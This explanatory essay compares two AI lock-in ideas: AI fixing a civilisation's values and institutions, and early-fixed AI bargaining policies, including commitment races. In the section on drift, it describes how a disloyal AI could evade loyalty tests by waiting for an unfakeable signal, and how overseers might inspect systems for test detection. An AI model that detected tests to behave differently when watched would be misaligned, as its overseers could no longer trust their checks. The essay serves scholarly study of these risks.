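# Lock-in of AI bargaining policies compared with lock-in of values and institutions

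## The two lock-in claims and what each says becomes fixed

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the world becomes far easier to predict, usually for a very long time. Human extinction is the clearest example. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the word for two different possibilities. In the first, AI lets someone fix in place a civilisation's values or the institutions that govern it. In the second, AI systems acquire early on a way of bargaining with each other, including how willing they are to fight, that is hard to change afterwards.

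*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to lock in values and institutions. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human. With AGI, the paper argues, people could store detailed specifications of a wide variety of goals without loss, and could build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It might preserve democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or obedience to whatever some chosen group of people would have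 wanted. The paper argues that such lock-in is feasible and only briefly discusses whether anyone would want it.

The bargaining claim is smaller and much less worked out. An early version is a single sentence in Stefan Torges's March 2021 article *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. The article considers whether humans could rely on later, more capable AI systems to make themselves compatible with each other. One reason for doubt is that development may by then have "locked in priors or strong preferences over bargaining solutions", by accident or on purpose. A prior is the belief an agent starts from about something it cannot observe, such as whether a rival's threat is a bluff. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one deal from the many that would leave everybody better off than no deal.

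Suppose two systems must agree on one of two splits, or both get nothing. One split gives 7 to the first system and 3 to the second, and the other gives 4 to each. A system built to maximise the total will hold out for 7 and 3, while one built to equalise payoffs will hold out for 4 and 4. Both rules are defensible, but if neither system can give up its rule, both get nothing.

### Three ways to define lock-in

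Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterwards. They mean uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still treats the weather and the DNA of people not yet born as random.

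This covers extinction, as well as a case in which independent groups send waves of colonists into space in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again, even though no one rules all the colonies and they may keep changing forever. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about a special case, global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those previously possible and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They still find the term useful for something that lasts millions of years and then ends, for example when the civilisation meets aliens.

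They admit that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains open to argument, because both make the future predictable. The definition also implies that a feature that was predictable all along cannot become locked in. This matters for bargaining because if every sufficiently capable AI would end up bargaining the same sensible way, whatever its early training, early training locks in nothing.

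The philosopher Toby Ord bases his account of lock-in on the ability to change the future, whereas Finnveden and colleagues use probability. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. On this account, lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", which is close to what most people would mean by the word. But it is hard to say for whom change is impossible. If an AI guardian were built to dislike certain reforms, for example, it would be unclear whether it was unable to permit them or merely unwilling. Finnveden and colleagues drop the definition because questions like this have no good answer.

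William MacAskill raises the same difficulty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If lock-in requires that change be impossible, the definition excludes a dictator who could relax the rules at any time but never does, which is a central example of what people fear. Defining lock-in as a state that persists also fails. A loose test for "the same state" includes things nobody would call lock-in, while a strict test excludes a society caught forever in cycles of boom and bust. The definition also excludes events that determine the future's course without keeping society in one state. Whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence arrives might shape everything that follows, even if the winner's form of government changes many times.

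MacAskill calls the definition of lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues the best available, but notes that it has no sharp boundary because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". MacAskill therefore prefers the term persistent path-dependence, which means an effect that could easily have failed to happen, will last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future. The third condition makes this concept narrower than lock-in in one respect, because a feature could be completely fixed and make no difference to how good the future is. Persistent path-dependence is also a matter of degree. MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

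Economists used the terms "lock-in" and "path dependency" before AI researchers did. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Paul David and Brian Arthur argued in the 1980s that inefficient technologies can become industry standards and stay so for long periods. David also cautioned against reading Arthur's use of "lock-in" too literally. The AI literature keeps the idea that small early events can decide which standard wins, but applies it over far longer periods.

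### Bargaining, bargaining policies and commitments

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a June 2026 post, Anthony DiGiovanni follows Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* in using "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. This includes litigation, algorithmic trading, diplomacy between national AGI projects, and talks about the rules for settling space.

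In DiGiovanni's model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each credibly tell the other what they demand or offer and what they will do if the talks fail, such as leave the resource alone or start a conflict. An agent's bargaining policy is the procedure that produces both. If Alice insists on 50% of the resource and Bob on 70%, their demands add up to 120%, so both carry out their plans for failed talks. A policy can also depend on the other agent's policy. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's policy would make him eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight over any disagreement.

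Two agents that will fight unless they receive at least shares *a* and *b* can settle only if *a* + *b* is no more than 1. An agent that insists on at least 70% can therefore settle with one that will accept 30%, but an agent that insists on at least 50%, which most people would call fair, will end up fighting one that insists on 70%. Fixing one agent's policy determines what it will demand and what it will do when refused, but whether anybody gets hurt also depends on how the others respond.

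Much of the theory depends on credible commitment. Jesse Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who conspicuously throws out the steering wheel leaves the other no sensible choice except to swerve. The Effective Altruism Foundation's serialised version of the same agenda defines credibility as one agent having reason to believe that another will do what it says. Ordinary threats often lack credibility because the threatener gains nothing by carrying them out once the target has refused, so a clear-headed target ignores them. A threat becomes credible if the threatener convinces the target that it has made backing down impossible or attached a penalty to it.

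AI systems might be better than people at making binding commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Such commitments can be used for peace as readily as for threats, since an agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if its counterpart has bound itself in the same way. DiGiovanni also counts it as a commitment when an agent changes its own values or decision rule. Bargaining lock-in and value lock-in can therefore overlap, as when an AI makes itself care about never accepting less than half and so locks in both a bargaining policy and a value.

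### Where the two arguments came from

The argument about values and institutions goes back at least to Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form one, and noted that surveillance and mind control might make it "perpetually stable". Ord then classed inescapable dystopia, like extinction, as a form of existential catastrophe, and MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to value lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues added an account of how to keep a goal intact and stop anybody from overthrowing its guardians. MacAskill's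 2025 essay added more mechanisms and dropped the requirement of a single ruler, because separate powers that can each defend their own territory could hold on to it indefinitely.

The bargaining argument developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was looking for ways to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. It believed that some of the largest s-risks involve agents who cause suffering deliberately, and that designing AI systems to be more cooperative was among the most promising remedies. In an agenda published in January 2020, Clifton asked whether engineers must deal with some path dependencies early so that AI systems can later inspect each other's workings. Torges extended the worry to bargaining dispositions themselves and added a regress, in which two systems that want a shared rule for dividing things must first bargain over which rule to use, and each rule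 favours somebody. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) then set out two conditions for such work to be worth doing at all. Capable AIs must sometimes fail to avoid conflicts that do them serious harm, and making AIs do what their overseers want must not be enough to solve the problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) contains the current form of the worry, which is that AIs, or the humans working with them, will lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

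The two lines of work have mostly developed separately, but they overlap in places. Bostrom describes a singleton that has no ruler and consists of a moral code whose followers favor one another, so that joining is advantageous and the code spreads to everyone. This is close to a bargaining norm that everyone has adopted. More recently, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises the possibility that some mutually beneficial deals are available only while the parties share uncertainty about the future, which would be a reason to make them early. Such a deal would fix an agreement, but the parties' bargaining policies could still change afterward.

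### Whether a fixed bargaining policy counts as lock-in

Torges wrote before Finnveden and colleagues had published their definition, so we have to infer how the two fit together. Torges uses "locked in" to describe a system whose priors or preferences limit what it can later do about bargaining problems. This falls well short of lock-in in the general sense, because a developer might retire the system within a year, and its bargaining policy would end with it. The bargaining claim qualifies only if the fixed policy makes some important feature of the long-run future more predictable, which it could do in two ways.

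One way lock-in could happen is for the bargaining policy itself to persist. The first generation of powerful AIs might design or train the next and pass on its demands and its plans for failed talks, as might each later generation. How powerful actors bargain would then become predictable. If the policy rests on a preference, such as spite or attachment to a particular idea of fairness, this is value lock-in, though of an unusual kind of value. If it rests on a prior or a binding commitment, it is not value lock-in, because the agents could hold quite ordinary values and still keep ending up in conflict. The policy could have lasting effects even if only some powerful actors held it. If one actor had an unshakeable demand for 70%, its rivals might learn to accept 30%, which would avoid war but leave a lopsided division of resources in place.

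The other way is for a short-lived policy to cause a lasting outcome. Torges holds that the worst bargaining failures between AI systems could end in human extinction or something worse, and that lesser ones could waste much of what humanity might have gained from space. Extinction is lock-in by any definition, and the policy that led to it needs to last only until the talks break down. Peaceful bargains can also have lasting outcomes. If star systems are far easier to defend than to conquer, as MacAskill thinks plausible, then whoever negotiates the first allocation may shape the distribution of power indefinitely, even if they later become more reasonable.

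This second way also meets MacAskill's three conditions fairly well. Torges suggests that an AI's priors may come from something as arbitrary as the random values its weights start with before training, so the outcome could easily have been different. Duration is the harder condition to meet, because many wars end with both sides negotiating again. Torges considers this objection and answers it only in part, arguing that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make further negotiation impossible. Even a war that killed everyone might not fix what comes after humans. MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than half, provided most other mammals survive, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died.

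The bargaining claim can count as lock-in only with an extra premise, either about inheritance or about how much damage one failure can do. Torges offers the article as a sketch with illustrative models and does not supply the premise about inheritance.

### Four questions for the comparison

The first question to ask about both claims is what preserves the locked-in feature. An institution like those Finnveden and colleagues describe would keep copies of its founding goals and use AI systems to check other AI systems for drift. A bargaining policy might survive because nobody gets round to rewriting it, or because its holder made a commitment designed to resist rewriting.

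The two kinds of lock-in also often differ in whether the holder wants the feature changed. A ruler with fixed values will usually want to keep them, since any others look worse by those values. An agent whose habit of fighting harms it may have good reason to drop the habit, unless it values the habit itself or the habit is useful because rivals believe the agent can't drop it.

The two claims also differ in who else could change what becomes fixed. The strongest cases of institutional lock-in involve a power with no rivals left, whereas bargaining needs at least two parties, so someone outside the agent always has an interest in how it bargains and may have some means of changing that.

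Value lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues use the term, requires a feature to last for millions of years. A bargaining policy must last about as long if the claim is that the policy itself persists, but a policy that starts a catastrophic war only has to last through a negotiation.

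## How advanced AI could hold values and institutions fixed

Regimes built to last have so far ended because leaders died, successors wanted something else, generals switched sides, foreign armies invaded, or new technologies changed what people believed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would let a sufficiently determined group remove all of these causes. The group would have to make a lasting record of what it wants, build AI systems that pursue it, keep those systems from drifting from that goal, and stop everyone else from interfering.

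### Storing a set of values

Writing lets the dead influence the living, but it carries little information. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that modern technology has created, and they didn't write down enough for us to work out what they would have said. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would let people store whole minds instead. One way would be whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that would answer questions as that person would. If that proves too hard, an institution's founders could talk through edge cases at length with a purpose-built AI and then save a copy of it. Either way, people could consult the founders' views after the founders had died. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that can conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

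Hardware fails, so the saved mind needs protection from errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next inspection. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies fail. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance that exactly three fail is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or about 0.0000098. Including the chance of four or five failures barely changes the total, which is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single copy.

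After each inspection, the institution replaces the bad copies so that damage doesn't accumulate. A one in 100,000 chance of failure per inspection is still too high for a million years of annual inspections, since it would produce roughly ten failures. With nine copies, the chance of even one failure over that period falls to about 1%.

The calculation multiplies the copies' risks together, which is valid only if the copies fail independently, meaning that one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose that a tenth of each copy's 1% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty update sent to all five. All five then fail together once in 1,000 inspections, about a hundred times as often as the majority failed before. Adding copies doesn't reduce this risk if they receive the same update. Finnveden and colleagues accept independence for small hardware faults but not for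 events like a meteor strike, which would destroy everything on a computer at once. They therefore suggest keeping copies in many places and replacing each one as it is lost.

In the online discussion of the paper, Finnveden estimated the redundancy needed to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The estimate uses a reported failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumes that once a day the computer resets all copies of each bit to the majority value. With one copy, a given bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies, nearly every bit survives, but the petabyte would probably still contain about a million errors. With five, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without errors. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, to guard against earthquakes and careless deletions, takes 25 times the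 original storage. Applying that overhead to everything a civilisation computes would be a heavy burden, but applying it to a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would add little to the total. The estimate also assumes that somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out drives.

Running a mind without errors requires more than storing it reliably, because mistakes can build up from one calculation to the next. The solution is again to repeat each part of the work several times on different hardware and pass on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues cite results going back to John von Neumann, according to which a computation of *w* steps needs only about *w* log *w* steps with this protection. Going from a million steps to a trillion therefore only doubles the redundancy needed per step.

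Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, accepts this part of the argument. It contrasts digital storage with North Korea, where each new leader differed in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. It also reports that nobody has worked explicitly on the error-correction point since the original paper.

### Replacing human supporters

A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials, who all have aims of their own. Many coups succeed because these people either launch them or stand aside. If AI systems aligned with the institution's goal did this work instead, there would be nobody to carry out this kind of rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues call a system "aligned" if it pursues the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and if any failures are honest mistakes rather than attempts to undermine the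 institution.

Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control something far smarter than they are. A power that can forbid rival AI systems can use safety methods that would be too slow and expensive in a competitive market. The AI's values also needn't match the founders' exactly. The founders might choose an AI that mostly shares their values, and never has to hand over power, rather than a long line of human heirs who each inherit those values imperfectly.

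If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge. They don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible then, but they doubt that ordinary human politics would continue.

### Why perfect storage does not prevent drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but not that an AI's goals will stay the same. An AI that acts in the world must keep learning, and its goals depend on concepts whose meaning can shift as it learns. Suppose it must enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. A thousand years later, it will have to judge devices that the founders never imagined, and its concept of a weapon may have changed even though the file containing the ban is intact.

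How much this matters depends on how an AI's values are stored. If they sit in a separate component, such as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, the AI can learn without changing them, and protecting that component would largely keep them stable. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. Finnveden and colleagues admit that if AGI's values are similarly spread out, it is hard to be confident that new experiences would never shift them. They respond that an institution can keep pursuing the same goals even if its individual members' values sometimes shift.

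The main technique is resetting, in which the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind for each difficult case, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgment. Because any briefing can be slanted, the institution can start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and have them discuss the case. If the verdict depends on the order, and the copies agree that it shouldn't, something has gone wrong. The institution can also have less-informed copies question better-informed ones. If a short, accurate summary of what a better-informed copy now wants would horrify the original, that is a sign that its values have drifted.

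Constant resetting would make everyday work impossible, so AI systems with long-running jobs would answer to supervisors that had been exposed to less information. For example, a research AI might spend years on a problem while copies of it that had spent far less time on the subject approved each new design. Testers could also put systems through simulated crises to see whether they stay loyal. A disloyal system might wait for a signal that the testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system closely whenever such a signal appears, and inspecting its internal workings for signs that it is trying to detect tests.

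These techniques remove a historical source of change: succession, meaning new people with new views taking over. It is hard to say how important succession has been. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's judgment that it was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, ending aging would add little stability to a dictatorship by itself, and most of the extra stability would have to come from resets, supervision and loyal enforcement.

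Majority votes can also correct drift, but only if the drift is random. If a clever but mistaken argument persuades every copy, they will all vote the same wrong way, just as the faulty update ruined all five files. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution concerned enough about this could keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, give up philosophy, or halt technological progress as well. When a reader doubted that any filter could catch every misleading argument, Finnveden replied that the institution could succeed by being "unreasonably conservative", with most AIs sticking narrowly to their jobs and none doing anything that resembles ethics. Finnveden added that this seems like a bad idea. Halting technological progress could also be fatal, since a civilisation that does so too early may never leave Earth, which the ageing Sun will eventually make uninhabitable.

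With these options, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This seems right for an institution that is willing to stagnate. The case is weaker for one that wants to keep learning, because it must tell good reasons for changing its mind from bad ones, and the copies it would consult share the same blind spots.

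### Keeping everyone else from interfering

Foreign powers ended many regimes that might otherwise have survived. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a society without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and the argument assumes an institution that already dominates everybody else.

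Such an institution could still face resistance from its own population. Strikes and boycotts would do little harm, because its AI systems could produce everything it needs, so rebels would have to attack it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of assigning one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, and they expect the price to fall far enough for universal surveillance to take up only a small share of a rich economy. They doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing rival armies or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about computer hacking, which could do more damage where power is highly centralised.

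New technology has also changed values in the past. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would end once a civilisation had invented everything important, known as technological maturity. They might stop mattering sooner, because a faction that starts with nothing is unlikely to overtake a dominant one with a single invention. The largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AI systems running on nuclear power wouldn't need. Earth-based civilisations must still end when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and those that spread into space may eventually meet aliens or run out of usable energy.

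### Immortality, design and self-modification

MacAskill accepts this account and adds that people could also control the future without setting up an institution to do so, for example by becoming immortal. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have ruled indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect, since whoever held power when it arrived could keep it.

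People could also design their successors. MacAskill argues that most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and that their makers will choose what these minds want. A dictator could then design a population that sincerely supports the regime, and rule it without surveillance. Designing successors could also hold values fixed in a free society. Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designs its children to share its morals may end that progress without meaning any harm.

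Finally, people may learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could become permanently certain of a religion, and a political extremist could prove their loyalty by adopting an unbreakable preference for one party. Communities might also pressure ordinary members to make themselves incapable of holding shameful opinions. People would have little reason to reverse some edits, such as choosing to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey.

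### How likely any of this is

Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and disruption as solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have found every source of change. They are most confident that a civilisation confined to Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates concern whether such a society is possible, and the probability that anyone will build one could be much lower. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost no humans would want an institution whose goal they could never change.

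MacAskill, by contrast, offers a forecast. He guesses that this century will settle about a third of the variance in the future's value, and his guess covers much besides AGI-run institutions. The third is an expected value, so it could reflect a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing.

MacAskill expects people to use these powers mainly because rulers have so often tried to do the same with weaker ones. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Rulers who expected to live forever would also have selfish reasons to protect their position. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI could speed up history so much that a person would live through many wars and shifts of power, and would need unusually stable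 institutions to survive.

They also argue, more abstractly, that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. A chance of one in 1,000 per year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. But this argument is little help in predicting when lock-in will happen or which values will win, and people who fear lock-in may work to lower the yearly chance. MacAskill, for example, warned in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that fixing today's best guesses forever could preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

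### Hanson, Karnofsky and the role of competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values or control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change. Software doesn't die either, but he says it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would be in a separate module, and thinks one AI system is unlikely to suddenly outpace the others and take over.

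Immortality is a good reason to think advanced AI could hold values and institutions fixed, but Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on it alone. Nations change partly because new people keep joining them, and a nation run by copies of one carefully tested mind would lack that source of change. The comparison with software raises a problem, however. A program copied bit for bit stays the same but can become useless as the systems around it change, and a mind restored after a million years might similarly struggle to understand the world around it. Briefing it about the new world would help, but could also cause its values to drift.

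Hanson's doubts about a takeover continue an exchange from 2021, when he used his blog, Overcoming Bias, to criticise Holden Karnofsky's claim that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky conceded that the original discussion had been "pretty hand-wavy" and accepted that societies might still compete even if technology eliminated death, disorder and natural disasters. Governments with complete control at home could still attack each other.

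Karnofsky gave several reasons why competition might nevertheless end. Whoever first automated research might soon be centuries ahead of everyone else. The major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. Even if competition continued, its results might be predictable. Karnofsky thought this already followed from the Overcoming Bias critique's picture of a far future in which nearly everyone spends nearly all their time working to survive. Whether such a future counts as locked in depends on whether it could have been avoided.

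Finnveden also grants that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, and defends the alternative mainly as plausible. Hanson's objection therefore weakens forecasts of lock-in more than the claim that it is possible. To avoid lock-in, MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* that humanity spend centuries debating its values before making irreversible choices, and he considers rules to stop any country from growing too large. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such a pause could itself fix values in place. MacAskill acknowledges part of the problem, writing that we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

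### If reflection leads everyone to the same values

Careful thinkers might end up with similar values wherever they started. They might discover objective moral truths. Or they might find reasons to cooperate with distant civilisations that reason as they do, an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds, and so come to behave in similar ways. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, if so, their claim that many different sets of values could be made stable would hold only for institutions that refused to conduct certain philosophical enquiries.

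This reply still allows for lock-in, but makes the danger depend on how open a society is to argument. An open society might converge on good values and keep them, while a closed-minded one could hold on to bad ones. Finnveden guesses that competent civilisations trying to get things right would probably succeed, at least where there is a right answer, but is more pessimistic about those strongly attached to their current views. The people who most want to rule permanently may also be the least interested in finding out whether they are wrong.

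### Which techniques would preserve a bargaining policy

Finnveden and colleagues don't ask whether their techniques would preserve a bargaining policy, so we have to infer the answer. Storage clearly would, because a bargaining policy can be as simple as "take half or fight." That rule needs less interpretation than "preserve democracy," which requires a mind to interpret it, but someone still has to decide what counts as half of a solar system.

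Resets might preserve a bargaining policy that nobody had chosen to keep. An institution that saves a whole mind to preserve its values also saves the mind's sense of fairness and its beliefs about when rivals are bluffing. If that mind tended to dismiss serious threats as bluffs, each reset would erase what earlier copies had learned from their mistakes, unless the briefing included it. A majority vote among the copies wouldn't help, because they would all have the same tendency.

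Supervision would often allow a bargaining policy to change. Supervisors check whether a system still serves the institution's goal, and a system that stops making reckless threats because they keep backfiring serves it better, so a competent supervisor should approve the change. The founders could prevent this by making the bargaining policy part of the goal, but then they would be locking in a value as well.

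Self-modification is at least as well suited to locking in a bargaining policy as it is to locking in a religion, because it is one way to make a demand credible. But defences against outsiders work poorly for bargaining policies. An institution has hardly anyone left to bargain with once it has subdued everyone else. While it still has rivals, though, it can't stop them from making a bad policy harmful to it.

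MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves by building a treaty into all of their military and police AIs, provided that each could inspect the other's systems. This would fix one bargain but leave each country free to bargain differently over everything else. Finnveden and colleagues describe something closer to a stored bargaining policy in their discussion of a civilisation whose branches spread across many galaxies. Two branches may develop different methods before they meet again, so the civilisation could give both of them, in advance, identical and perfectly preserved procedures for settling their differences. Those procedures would survive in the same way as the civilisation's values, and they should prevent conflict because both branches would follow them.

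## How an AI's bargaining policy could become fixed early

Researchers who study AI conflict worry mostly about bargaining policies that become fixed by accident or in haste, though an institution can also preserve one on purpose. An AI might commit to a policy too soon because a rival might do so first. Its training might leave it with a rigid idea of fairness or a preference for harming competitors, and its design might give it no way to prove that it will keep a promise.

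### DiGiovanni's two phases

In DiGiovanni's model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource. Before a time called T, each agent settles on a program, the model's term for a bargaining policy. A program can respond to the other agent's program and to facts such as whether a third party is watching. T is the first moment when both agents know which program the other has committed to. After T, the agents bargain by following their programs.

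Anything that fixes a policy early must therefore happen before T. At each moment before then, an agent can do one of three things. It can credibly commit to some constraint on its program. It can open or close a channel for learning about the other agent's commitments, such as a server that both agents trust. Or it can prepare, by thinking further or by developing new ways to make commitments.

The constraints can be loose. Alice might hand the rest of the negotiation to a successor, or adopt a decision theory (a general rule for choosing between actions). Her developers might write a norm of impartial bargaining into a document that governs her behaviour and that outsiders can audit. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent may want to make a few broad commitments early and leave the details until it knows more. For lock-in, these partial commitments may matter more than the final choice of program,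 because Alice could make them long before she meets Bob or knows what they will divide.

An agent might close an information channel to discourage another agent from rushing to commit. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet credibly commit to. In the meantime, Bob might rush to commit to a high demand, expecting her to see it and give way. If she can show him that she isn't looking, he has less reason to do so. The tactic is risky, since Bob might be doing the same thing.

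DiGiovanni keeps several simplifying assumptions. All commitments are fully credible, and neither agent has private information, such as knowledge of its own military strength. Only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit part. The model also leaves out the choices of the humans who build the AIs. This is a large omission for studying early lock-in, since developers choose how to train the agents.

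DiGiovanni also drops several other common assumptions. The agents need not maximise expected utility, share a decision theory or be able to read each other's source code. Their abilities can change over time, and they can commit at different moments and in stages. DiGiovanni takes no position on whether one agent can force another to verify its commitments. The agents also need not play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. An agent making the best reply to a fixed demand for 60% would accept 40% if fighting were worse. Without the equilibrium assumption, an agent can be wrong about what the other will demand and find out too late.

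### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of such a mistake. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both bind their successors during that delay, then discover that their demands add up to 120%.

Some illustrative numbers show why each might take the risk. Suppose a fight would leave each side with 10%. If only one side binds its successor, it gets 60% and the other settles for 40%, and if neither does, they split the resource evenly. Let *q* be the probability, in Alice's view, that Bob binds his successor. Then her expected share is:

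- 60(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 60 − 50*q* if she binds hers
- 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 50 − 10*q* if she doesn't

Binding is better whenever *q* is below 25%. If both agents put *q* at 20%, each expects 50% from binding and 48% from holding back, so both bind and both end up with 10%. Their arithmetic was correct, but each underestimated how likely the other was to bind.

Without the delay, whoever moved second would see the other's commitment and accept 40%. With the delay, one remedy is for each AI to promise to drop its demand if it turns out to be incompatible with the other's. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI might expect a rival to exploit this promise by demanding more, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

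*Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni's follow-up to the model, examines this problem in more detail. Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before choosing his own. However, Alice can include a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first, because an agent that looks is probably planning to accommodate her. If the clause raises her demand from 60% to 80%, looking guarantees Bob peace but only 20% of the resource. If he doesn't fear a fight too much, he might prefer to commit without looking. Bob can face the same problem if he doesn't look but writes a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, because Alice's program can recognise such programs and demand more from them.

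Alice and Bob might avoid the problem if they reasoned alike and each expected the other to make the same choice, since both would then have reason to choose a fair demand. DiGiovanni argues that sharing a decision theory may not be enough for this, because two agents can still model the situation differently or focus on different evidence. On this view, it is more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, whose members can predict each other but not outsiders. Bob's past behaviour may not help Alice much either, because his earlier negotiations may have had lower stakes and he may since have changed his mind about how others reason.

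DiGiovanni argues only that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, even between very capable agents, and doesn't conclude that clashes are inevitable or that it is rational to risk them. The argument also concerns a single negotiation. The 60% demand matters in the long run only if the successors keep making it or the fight does permanent damage.

### Commitments made in a race

In the 60% example, each AI gains by binding its successor before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose actions entirely by their expected consequences generally have this incentive. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to credible threats, however unjust, unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control the behaviour of whoever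 commits later.

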